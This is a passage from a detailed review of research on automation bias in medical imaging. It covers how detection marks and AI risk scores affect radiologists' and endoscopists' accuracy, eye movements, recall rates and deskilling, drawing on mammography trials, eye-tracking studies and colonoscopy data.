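The researchers plotted the software's impact for every combination of cancer difficulty and reader ability, and found it positive in some regions and negative in others. They used the plot to choose dividing lines, then went back to the raw decisions. Sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points with the software (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers. It fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the six most able readers on the 15 difficult cancers.

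That second figure, a fall of 14.5 points, is based on very few decisions. Without the software, the six best readers recalled difficult cancers in 36 of 89 readings, so the fall amounts to about 13 recalls. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, which tends to exaggerate effects.

Another problem is that some of the readers selected as best by their scores without the software will have been lucky in those sessions and would be expected to do worse in any others. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because ability as they measured it was only weakly related to sensitivity. The 2008 analysis gives them some support. The researchers measured ability across both sets of readings, which largely removes the bias, and still estimated that the top 10 to 20 percent of readers did worse with the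 software on features of medium difficulty.

That estimate was for features the software had marked correctly, so missing marks can't explain it. In the 2013 models, the largest estimated fall, 43 points, was also for correctly marked cancers, and for a reader with the highest ability score in the trial. This figure is at the very edge of the data, so it deserves little weight by itself. When Povyakalo and colleagues divided the raw decisions of the six best readers by whether the software had marked the cancer, they found no significant effect in either group. The best readers may have missed some difficult cancers for reasons other than relying on the absence of marks. For example, the marks may have distracted them, or they may have seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful spot made them less suspicious of it.

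### A current detector and experienced readers

The ImageChecker in these studies analysed scanned film. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Nottingham study that used a current product from the company Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the software and read the same cases with it six weeks later. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

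Forty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 14 of those cancers. It had also put false marks on the images of 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the software (about ten of the 14) to 39 percent with it (five or six). Their eye movements on these cases also changed slightly, in a way that suggests they searched less.

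Specificity on the healthy women with false marks rose from 21 to 39 percent with the software, although false marks might be expected to cause false alarms. Readers had recalled almost four in five of these women without the software, so their mammograms must have looked suspicious even without the marks. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 and displayed the score, and readers may have taken a low score as a sign that a worrying spot was harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on her mammogram for recall without the software, and two did with it.

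The Lunit software therefore gave conclusions as well as pointing to regions, so the result doesn't measure the effect of marks alone. Even a missing mark gave some numerical information, because it meant the region had scored below 10. In the 2008 analysis, where marks had no scores, false marks made readers more suspicious of harmless spots.

Every reader also began without the software, so any change between the first and second reading could look like an effect of the marks. Memory or practice should have helped readers find more cancers the second time, which would make the true harm larger than the measured one. But readers may also have become stricter about whom to recall, since they recalled fewer women whose cancers the software had missed and fewer healthy women it had falsely marked. The typical reader recalled about four and a half fewer of the 14 women with cancer and two and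 a half fewer of the 14 healthy women, so strictness alone does not obviously explain the change. A third group that read the cases twice without the software would have made this much clearer.

AuntMinnie describes the study as a pilot. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists limitations that the researchers acknowledged: few healthy cases that the software had correctly left unmarked, a single vendor's product, and readers with little experience of using AI. Because the set had only six unmarked images of healthy women, an unmarked image was more likely to contain cancer than it would be in a clinic. Relying on unmarked images would lead readers to miss few cancers in ordinary screening, but it was bound to make them miss many here.

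Individual readers may also differ far more than a median suggests. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected abnormalities. The readings with boxes came first, the reverse of Nottingham's order. The radiologists' accuracy on abnormalities the software missed was as follows.

| Abnormalities without a box | With boxes elsewhere in the session | Without any boxes |
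|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Radiologist 3 | 58.3% | 41.7% |

The figures are consistent with only about a dozen such images, so the small improvements of two radiologists mean little. Radiologist 2's results are harder to dismiss. With the software, this reader's accuracy rose from 82.3 to 99.0 percent on correctly boxed abnormalities but fell by 50 points on those without a box. Overall sensitivity hardly changed, because the software missed so few abnormalities.

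In all three mammogram datasets, readers with the software found fewer of the cancers it had missed than readers without it, which counts against the safety-net argument. The weakness of one study is usually absent from another. The 2004 experiment used different readers, the original trial compared readers with themselves, and the Nottingham study used modern software. Readers therefore probably miss more of what software leaves unmarked, but how much more is much less certain. The estimates range from under 4 percentage points to 32, and the largest comes from a small study with scored marks and a fixed order. The smallest counts individual features while the others count decisions about whole cases, so the range is only a rough guide.

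### Would better detectors solve the problem?

A better detector leaves fewer cancers unmarked, which limits the harm that relying on it can do. In the invented example with 100 cancers, a reader with better software found more cancers than she had alone, even though she no longer caught any of the unmarked ones. That gain depends on her acting on the correct marks, which readers don't always do. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers who settled disagreements sometimes overruled the AI when it had recalled a woman whose cancer was found later. In about half of these cases, the AI had located the cancer correctly.

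Current detectors still leave many cancers unmarked. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system detected 54.1 percent of cancers, and the first human reader detected 43.7 percent. These figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram, some of which nobody could have seen at the time.

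The makers of a detector can reduce its misses by having it mark more images, but it may have to mark many more. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a study in which AI caught 74.4 percent of cancers and flagged 14.0 percent of examinations when only its "elevated risk" results counted as positive. When "intermediate risk" results counted too, it caught 94.0 percent of cancers but flagged 41.8 percent of examinations, about three times as many.

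This makes the Nottingham researchers' advice hard to follow. According to AuntMinnie, they want vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks. The typical reading took 25 seconds for a case without marks and 34 seconds for a case with four or more. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more cancers only by adding marks, so a vendor needs a better detector to meet both requests.

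The cancers that the software leaves unmarked are also likely to be harder for people to find. In the British trial, the ImageChecker correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones, according to Povyakalo and colleagues. If a detector improved by picking up the easier cancers first, those it still missed would be ones that readers are bad at finding with or without marks, so the correction rate would fall even if nobody relied on the software.

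*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives some idea of the size of the problem. Either an AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and a radiologist then made the final decision. As first readers, the AI caught 83.6 percent of the cancers and the radiologists caught 84.3 percent, so the second reader had almost the same number of misses to correct. Final sensitivity rose to 90.7 percent when a radiologist read first, but only to 85.2 percent when the AI did. The AI's misses may have been harder to see, or the second readers may have deferred to it. In either case, a hospital gets less protection from its second reader, but more training would help only if the cause was deference.

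The remaining misses may be acceptable where women are screened every year. Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the cancers their AI missed were few and often small. They concluded, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result without harming patients in an annual screening programme. A small tumour that everyone misses this year may still be small at the next annual mammogram, but British women usually wait three years between screening invitations, which gives a missed tumour longer to grow.

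The studies of unmarked cancers also do not show that software makes readers worse overall. Researchers include many software failures in their test sets to measure how readers respond, so failures are more common in these sets than in practice. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read 150 cases more accurately with AI by an overall measure, though their average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the Nottingham result with a study published a week later, in which AI helped general radiologists detect more cancers. The two findings are compatible because software can help a reader find more cancers among those it marks than it causes her to miss among those it doesn't.

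As the software misses fewer cancers, though, readers have fewer chances to learn what its misses look like. A British screening reader examines at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, about 40 of those mammograms will contain cancer. Software that misses a quarter of cancers would leave ten of the 40 unmarked, and software that misses 5 percent would leave two. If the reader misses those two, she may not find out until the women return with symptoms, possibly years later.

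The reader would also be slow to notice if the software got worse. Google's system needed a new threshold when researchers tried it on current cases at 12 British sites, because its scores had shifted. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial on the Nottingham study that even experienced readers who are used to good software might overlook a change after an update. According to Hall, Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

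## How marks change where people look and what they make of it

Suppose the radiologist in the opening scene has the marks on her screen from the start and misses the faint tumour because it is unmarked. She may have checked the marked spots and stopped searching before her eyes reached the tumour. Or she may have looked straight at it, wondered about it, and decided that the software would have marked it if it mattered. Searching more would address the first problem, but a radiologist who takes the missing mark as reassurance could search for another minute and still send the woman home.

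Accuracy figures look the same in both cases, so researchers use eye trackers, which record where a person's gaze pauses (a fixation) and for how long. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine used fixations to sort the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. They called a miss a search error if the radiologist's eyes never settled on the nodule. If she fixated on it for less than 600 milliseconds, they called it a recognition error, assuming she had not picked the nodule out from the background. If she looked for longer, they called it a decision error. About 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent were recognition errors and 45 percent were decision errors, so radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

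If missing marks make people stop searching early, people should look at less of the image and make more search errors. If missing marks reassure people, decision errors should rise, because people will be more inclined to call an unmarked spot harmless after finding it. Recognition errors don't clearly fit either explanation, since people may glance at a spot only briefly because they are hurrying or because their attention is still on a mark elsewhere. The 600-millisecond cut-off is also crude. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off will misclassify some errors.

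### Searching less of the image

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested whether marks lead people to search an image less completely. They asked 47 people without medical training to find a letter T among Ls while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For some participants, simulated software marked 75 percent of the Ts and 10 percent of the Ls. These participants looked at less of the image than those without marks, and they missed more of the Ts that the software had left unmarked.

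Drew told AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out, although the team had designed the system to be about as good as commercial software. There were three marked targets for every unmarked one, so for the two effects to cancel exactly, the detection rate for unmarked targets would have to fall by three times as many percentage points as the rate for marked targets rose.

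However, the participants with marks don't seem to have finished sooner. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that the 2012 experiment did not find the shorter response times that usually go with early stopping. The marks apparently led people to spend more of their time on the marked areas and less on everything else, which a minimum reading time would do little to correct.

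Moher and his co-authors then tested whether people search less because a bright mark catches the eye or because they have learned to rely on it. They assigned 163 people, nearly all recruited online, to three groups for a similar letter search. The first group saw no marks. The second saw a red circle that surrounded the target in 75 percent of the images that had one, and a distractor in the rest. For the third group, the circle surrounded the target 25 percent of the time. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

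Without circles, participants found 63 percent of the targets. When a circle was in the wrong place, participants given unreliable circles found 62 percent and those given reliable circles found 42 percent. The circles looked identical in both groups, so their brightness cannot explain the difference. Participants must have learned how reliable the circles were and adjusted their search. The reliable circles still helped overall, raising the share of all targets found to 78 percent.

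This adjustment was partly sensible. One image in three contained a target. When a circle surrounded a distractor, the chance of a target elsewhere was 1 in 5 in the reliable condition and 3 in 7 in the unreliable condition, so in the unreliable condition a wrong circle was a reason to keep looking. Participants with reliable circles were drawing the kind of inference that makes an unmarked mammogram reassuring, and it led them to miss more of the uncircled targets.

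Search times on images with no target are also consistent with incomplete search. Participants without circles took about 4.4 seconds to decide that there was no target. Those with reliable circles took 3.3 seconds when a circle was present and 3.5 seconds when it was not, so they were faster even on images without a circle. The experiment can't show how leaving out the circle affects accuracy, because in the groups with circles, every image with a target also had a circle.

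### When cancers are rare

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, used a task closer to real screening than finding letters in noise. They pasted tumours into real mammograms, though their participants were also untrained. They studied rarity because people miss a larger share of targets that seldom appear, and cancer is rare in screening.

In one experiment, 24 participants searched images for a type of tumour they had been shown. A red box, which appeared at the same time as the image, surrounded 60 percent of the tumours. Another 20 percent had a box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20 percent had no box. A later experiment used four cancerous masses and four benign ones, and asked participants who reported a mass to say which type it was. Separate groups did the same tasks without boxes.

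| Cancers missed | Inside the box | Box elsewhere | No box on the image | Group without software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known tumour, common | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| One known tumour, rare | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| Several kinds of mass, common | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Several kinds of mass, rare | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 20.0% |

In the rare condition, 2 percent of the images contained a cancer. With one known tumour to find, participants with the software missed 25.8 percent of the cancers in images without a box, while the group that never had software missed 10.2 percent. Participants missed more cancers when there was no box than when the box was in the wrong place, as one would expect if they treated an image without a box as almost certainly clear. Only 1 in 188 images without a box contained a tumour, compared with 1 in 16 images with a box.

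Participants with the software also spent less time on images without a box. They took 0.67 seconds on average to pass a healthy one, while the group without software took 0.93 seconds. But the software group had to get through 5,000 images in the rare condition and the other group only 1,000, so boredom may have caused some of the hurry and some of the misses.

The results for several kinds of mass are less clear. When cancers were common, participants with software missed more of the unboxed ones than the group without it. When cancers were rare, participants with software missed 16.3 or 24.4 percent of the unboxed ones, depending on whether there was a box elsewhere in the image, while the group without software missed 20.0 percent. But in the rare condition, participants with software also reported a mass in 47 percent of the healthy images with a box and 32 percent of those without one,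 compared with 13 percent for the group without software. People who report a mass that often will be right about some cancers they never saw, so the miss rates probably understate how much the boxes interfered with their search.

### Calling an unmarked mass benign

The same experiment also tests reassurance, because it separates finding a mass from judging it. When participants reported a mass on an image with a cancer outside the box, they correctly called it cancer 60 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for cancers inside the box. A new group of 24, working only with common masses, got 72 percent right outside the box and 82 percent inside it. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants had come to believe that any mass outside the box was likely to be benign, but say they are not sure of the cause.

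Two results count against this explanation. If participants leaned towards "benign" for anything outside the box, they should have done better on benign masses there, but they did slightly worse. And if a missing mark were reassuring in itself, participants should also have done worse on cancers in images without any box, but the first group correctly identified 74 percent of the cancers they reported on those images, about the same as inside a box.

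Guessing may explain part of the result. Participants reported a mass by pressing a key, without saying where it was. There were so many false alarms on boxed images that some participants must have responded to the box without noticing the mass outside it. They would then have had to guess the type of mass, which would lower accuracy for both cancerous and benign masses. Accuracy fell further for cancers, so reassurance may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

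### Targets that nobody expects

In both explanations, people use the absence of a mark as information. Military research on "cues", the psychologists' term for signals that direct attention, suggests that marks can also make people miss things that the marks carry no information about.

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight soldiers and eight civilians searched projected images of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards half of the targets and turned into a lock-on symbol once the target was in view. Occasionally the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which participants had been told to report before anything else but did not expect. The arrows helped them find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device.

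The arrow seems to have narrowed what participants noticed. Reassurance is a poor explanation, because an arrow pointing to a tank doesn't imply that there is no bomb beside it. Participants did better when the symbols stayed aligned with the terrain as they turned their heads than when the symbols stayed fixed on the display, which suggests that how a mark is drawn matters as well as what it indicates.

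Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible object because one's attention is elsewhere. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) reported three experiments with a video game in which players watched for threats and clicked on them. Marks could appear on a common type of threat but never on a rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and marks did not clearly make players miss it more, perhaps because they had a chance to learn that it existed. In the second, it appeared only once, and players with marks missed it more often than players without them, even when the marks were uninformative. The third, in virtual reality, reproduced this effect for informative marks, but players with uninformative marks performed much like those with none.

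Medical training does not prevent this sort of blindness. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists failed to notice it. Looking for nodules was enough to narrow their attention even though no software had marked the scans, so marks may strengthen this tendency. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every anomaly it detects. This would help radiologists notice those anomalies, but judging by the arrows in the terrain experiment, it could also make them more likely to miss the others.

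### Where radiologists look

Eye-tracking studies of medical readers show clearer benefits. In CT colonography, readers look for growths called polyps on a computer-generated flight through the patient's bowel. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British study in which 17 experienced and 25 inexperienced readers watched recordings of 15 such flights, each containing one polyp. With marks, the median time for readers' eyes to reach the polyp fell from 0.58 to 0.48 seconds, and correct identifications rose from 74 to 87 percent.

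A tenth of a second can matter in this task, because a polyp soon passes off the screen. But the study measured how marks help with the polyps they point to, and the researchers said a marked polyp might make readers overlook an unmarked one on screen at the same time. The marks held inexperienced readers' attention for longer. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, thought experienced readers might be less distracted because they know the software misses things.

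*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, reports eye tracking of the radiologists in the 2025 study mentioned earlier, who read more accurately with AI. The share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation fell from 11.1 percent without AI to 9.5 percent with it, while the time spent looking at the site of the cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed.

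This is the same shift of attention that Drew and his co-authors found in untrained people, but here it came with better decisions. The radiologists' gaze covered about a seventh less of the breast, and most of the tissue they skipped was presumably healthy. Even without AI they had looked directly at only about a tenth of it, so experts evidently don't need to inspect every part closely. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is as long as the software's output directs radiologists towards the cancer.

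Their software also gave each region a suspicion score from 1 to 100, so it was concluding as well as pointing. Gommers told RSNA that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists. But *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade summary of the study, reports that the rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly. Half of the women in the test had cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on the 2012 letter experiment, cautioned in a report by Hall (2025) that misses increase as disease becomes rarer.

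Marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists reading chest X-rays covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes than without. These figures are only for correctly boxed abnormalities, and the session with boxes came first, when the readers may have been more careful. Radiologist 2, whose accuracy on unboxed abnormalities fell by 50 points, was the quickest of the three, typically taking about five seconds per image with boxes while the others took 13 or more. This reader also covered the least of the lungs, both with and without boxes. A habit of searching little may make someone more dependent on the boxes, but the evidence here is from only one reader.

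In the Nottingham study, Taib and colleagues measured readers' gaze on the cancers that the AI had missed, which are the cases that matter most here. Experienced readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it. In a passage quoted by Hall, Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Pesapane goes further and writes that the gaze data "explained the mechanism".

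The change in gaze looks too small to explain the drop in sensitivity. The fixation rate fell by about 6 percent, while the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent, a relative drop of 45 percent. At 25 seconds per case, the median time for cases without marks, readers would have made about 12 fixations without AI and 11 with it. Over the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader would have made roughly ten fewer fixations and found four or five fewer cancers. Nearly half of the lost fixations would have had to reveal a tumour, although most fixations on a mammogram presumably land on normal tissue.

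However, a fixation rate doesn't show where people looked or when they stopped searching. The readers could have moved their gaze from the tumour to a false mark elsewhere while keeping almost the same rate. If so, incomplete search would explain more of the loss than the rate suggests. Familiarity with the cases probably doesn't explain the lower rate on the second reading, because it should have lowered the rate on correctly marked cancers too, and Hall quotes the researchers as finding no change in fixations when the AI was right.

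With AI, readers' average fixation on the images of healthy women with false marks shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, and they recalled fewer of these women. The marks drew attention to the spots in question, so the readers probably changed their minds about what they saw rather than overlooking it. They may have done the same with unmarked tumours. To find out, researchers would need to count how many of the missed tumours each reader had looked at and measure for how long, as Kundel and Nodine did for lung nodules.

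## What marking software did in clinics, and to skill

In most of the experiments described so far, cancer was far more common than it is in a clinic, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Radiologists in real screening programmes see roughly 200 women for each one with cancer, and they use the same software for months or years. Researchers who study these radiologists rarely know which cancers the software marked, so they can't calculate a correction rate. They can find out whether radiologists detected more cancers with the software, and how many more healthy women the radiologists recalled.

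### The first American clinics to use the marks

In April 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 43 American screening facilities. They had records of 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 and used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed within a year. Seven of the facilities started using the ImageChecker during that period, so the researchers could compare those seven before and after.

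| Seven facilities that adopted the software | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Radiologists recalled about three more women in every 100, and biopsies rose by 19.7 percent. Both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity easily could be, because the seven facilities screened only 156 women with cancer after adopting the software. The confidence interval for sensitivity with the software runs from 77 to 89 percent, which is compatible with a worthwhile gain or a small loss.

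One would expect the extra recalls if radiologists treated marks as a reason for suspicion, as readers in the British trial did. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software made nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 99 percent of them would still act on about 20. They also estimated that the software led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it helped find, and even that assumes the uncertain gain in sensitivity was real.

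The software may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. It is good at marking calcium deposits, a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. After clinics began using the software, DCIS rose from 28.1 to 37.4 percent of the cancers found. The detection rate for invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000 mammograms, a drop well within the range of chance.

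A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the same facilities as the cause. But the patients and radiologists there stayed much the same, and leaving out the first three months with the software made little difference, so early problems using it don't explain the result.

The American College of Radiology responded to the study within six weeks. ACR (2007) argued that accuracy had fallen because of extra false alarms, not because radiologists had missed more cancers. It also objected that the study's design could not show how many of the cancers radiologists would have missed without the software. Both points are fair, but the records also can't show how many cancers radiologists missed *because* of the software, since that too requires knowing what they would have done without it.

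The statement was less accurate about DCIS. ACR cited a statistically significant increase in DCIS detection, but the significant increase was in DCIS's share of all cancers found. The number of DCIS cases per 1,000 mammograms rose from 1.17 to 1.57, which could have been due to chance. ACR also argued that newer versions of the software might do better and that other studies had found a reader with CAD comparable to two radiologists, and larger studies soon tested both arguments.

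### One reader with marks against two without

In England, where two people read each mammogram, the practical question was whether the software could replace one of them. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women at three screening centres. The researchers assigned the women to double reading, to one reader with computer-aided detection, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. About 29,000 women had their mammograms read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two arrangements on the same mammograms.

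Double reading caught 199 of the 227 cancers in that group, and one reader with CAD caught 198. The reader with CAD recalled 3.9 percent of women, compared with 3.4 percent for double reading, a difference of about five women per 1,000. Every woman in the comparison was assessed both ways, so differences between patients can't explain the result. This is the best evidence from the older software that marks can be useful in practice.

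But no group had a single reader working without marks, so the trial doesn't directly measure what the marks added. Gilbert and her co-authors could infer that the marks added something, because earlier research had found that two readers detect more small cancers than one. How much the marks added depends on how well these readers would have done alone without them.

The nearly identical totals may also include cancers in different patients. Double reading could have caught up to 29 cancers that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD could have caught up to 28 that double reading missed. This hardly matters if a screening programme's only aim is to find as many cancers as before with fewer staff, but it matters a great deal if the second reader is there as an independent check.

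### Digital mammograms and more experienced users

Medicare, the American federal insurance programme, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using the software on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Digital images were also replacing film. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues could therefore check whether the earlier results had come from old technology and inexperienced users, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015).

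One study compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 that they read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 91.6 percent with it and 91.4 percent without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the findings.

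The extra false alarms of the earlier study had disappeared, but radiologists using CAD still found no more cancers. Perhaps they had learned to dismiss nearly all the marks, in which case the marks could do little harm or good. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20 percent, an optimistic assumption, a radiologist would find about one more cancer in every 1,000 women. To find it, she would have to act on that one mark while rejecting between 2,000 and 4,000 others.

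Their most worrying result is that 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without caught fewer cancers with it (83.3 percent, compared with 89.6 percent without it). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds that they would recall a woman with cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

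Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in ability, but they used the software at some sites and not at others, and those sites may have had different patients or equipment. Radiologists may also have used the software more for difficult mammograms. The comparison also includes few cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which at the study's overall cancer rate would include about 230 women with cancer. They would have missed about 24 of these cancers at the lower miss rate and 39 at the higher one, so the finding that the software did harm depends on a difference of about 15 cancers.

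Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. They suggest that radiologists may have overlooked cancers that the software left unmarked, which would fit the reading-room experiments. The study can't confirm this because the registries didn't record the marks. The researchers are much more confident that American insurers were paying over $400 million a year for software with no established benefit to patients.

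### A Swedish trial in which the AI also chose the number of readers

Detectors have improved greatly since then, and the largest trial of a current one had a much better outcome. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to reading with AI or to the usual two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports the main results. The outcome chosen in advance was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had missed and that were found between rounds or within two years of the last round. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) gives the trial's figures for cancers found at screening.

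| MASAI | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, overstates the result. The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the data do not establish a reduction. The study met its aim of showing that AI would not make the rate more than 20 percent worse.

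The rise in sensitivity is more convincing, though it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have gone undetected until a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can still save a life, but the trial would need longer follow-up to show how often it did.

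The AI in the MASAI trial did much more than point. According to AusDoc, it helped radiologists detect suspicious areas, but it also scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The score was therefore a conclusion about each woman, and it determined how many radiologists read her images. The radiologist Manisha Bahl makes a similar point in *Breast Imaging in Focus* (2026), describing the trial as answering a main concern about using AI as a "gatekeeper".

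The scoring cut the number of readings radiologists did by 44.2 percent compared with the other group, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader. It may also have improved accuracy, because radiologists could give more time and a second opinion to the few women at highest risk, but the improvement may instead have come from the marks or from radiologists knowing the score. Separating these explanations would require a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram and saw the marks but not the scores. MASAI had no such group, so its success is not evidence that pointing alone works.

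The trial offers some reassurance about how radiologists respond to low scores and missing marks. If these had made radiologists careless enough to miss many cancers they would otherwise have caught, more interval cancers should have appeared, especially since most women had one reader instead of two, but there was no such increase. The software may still have led radiologists to miss some cancers while helping them find others, as in the invented example of 100 cancers, but the gains were large enough to offset any such losses.

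The Korean study AI-STREAM, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, comes closer to testing detection help by itself. One radiologist read each mammogram, so the software did not decide how many people looked. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8 percent, and their recall rate did not change significantly. AI-STREAM was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, but its result is better than any the ImageChecker achieved in the American data. This suggests that the quality of the detector was a large part of the earlier problem.

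### A box around a polyp

None of these studies tested how well radiologists could still read without the software after a period of using it. Researchers have done this in colonoscopy, where the software does little more than point. The doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps as she withdraws it. Software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides what it is and whether to remove it.

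The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software's boxes raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

The gain is smaller for doctors who already find many lesions. The randomised trial *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) found no additional benefit for highly experienced doctors. Another, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), also did not show a higher detection rate with the software, and most of the additional adenomas doctors found were tiny. As in mammography, doctors also act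 on false marks. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), they remove 11 to 39 percent more harmless polyps with the software than without it.

The benefit may even depend on the time of day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026) reports on 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With boxes, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9 percent of later ones. Without boxes, the figures were 39.4 and 40.9 percent. General tiredness should have lowered the rate with or without boxes, so the doctors had probably grown tired of the alerts. With later patients, they did about as well with the software as without it.

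### Polish doctors on the days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

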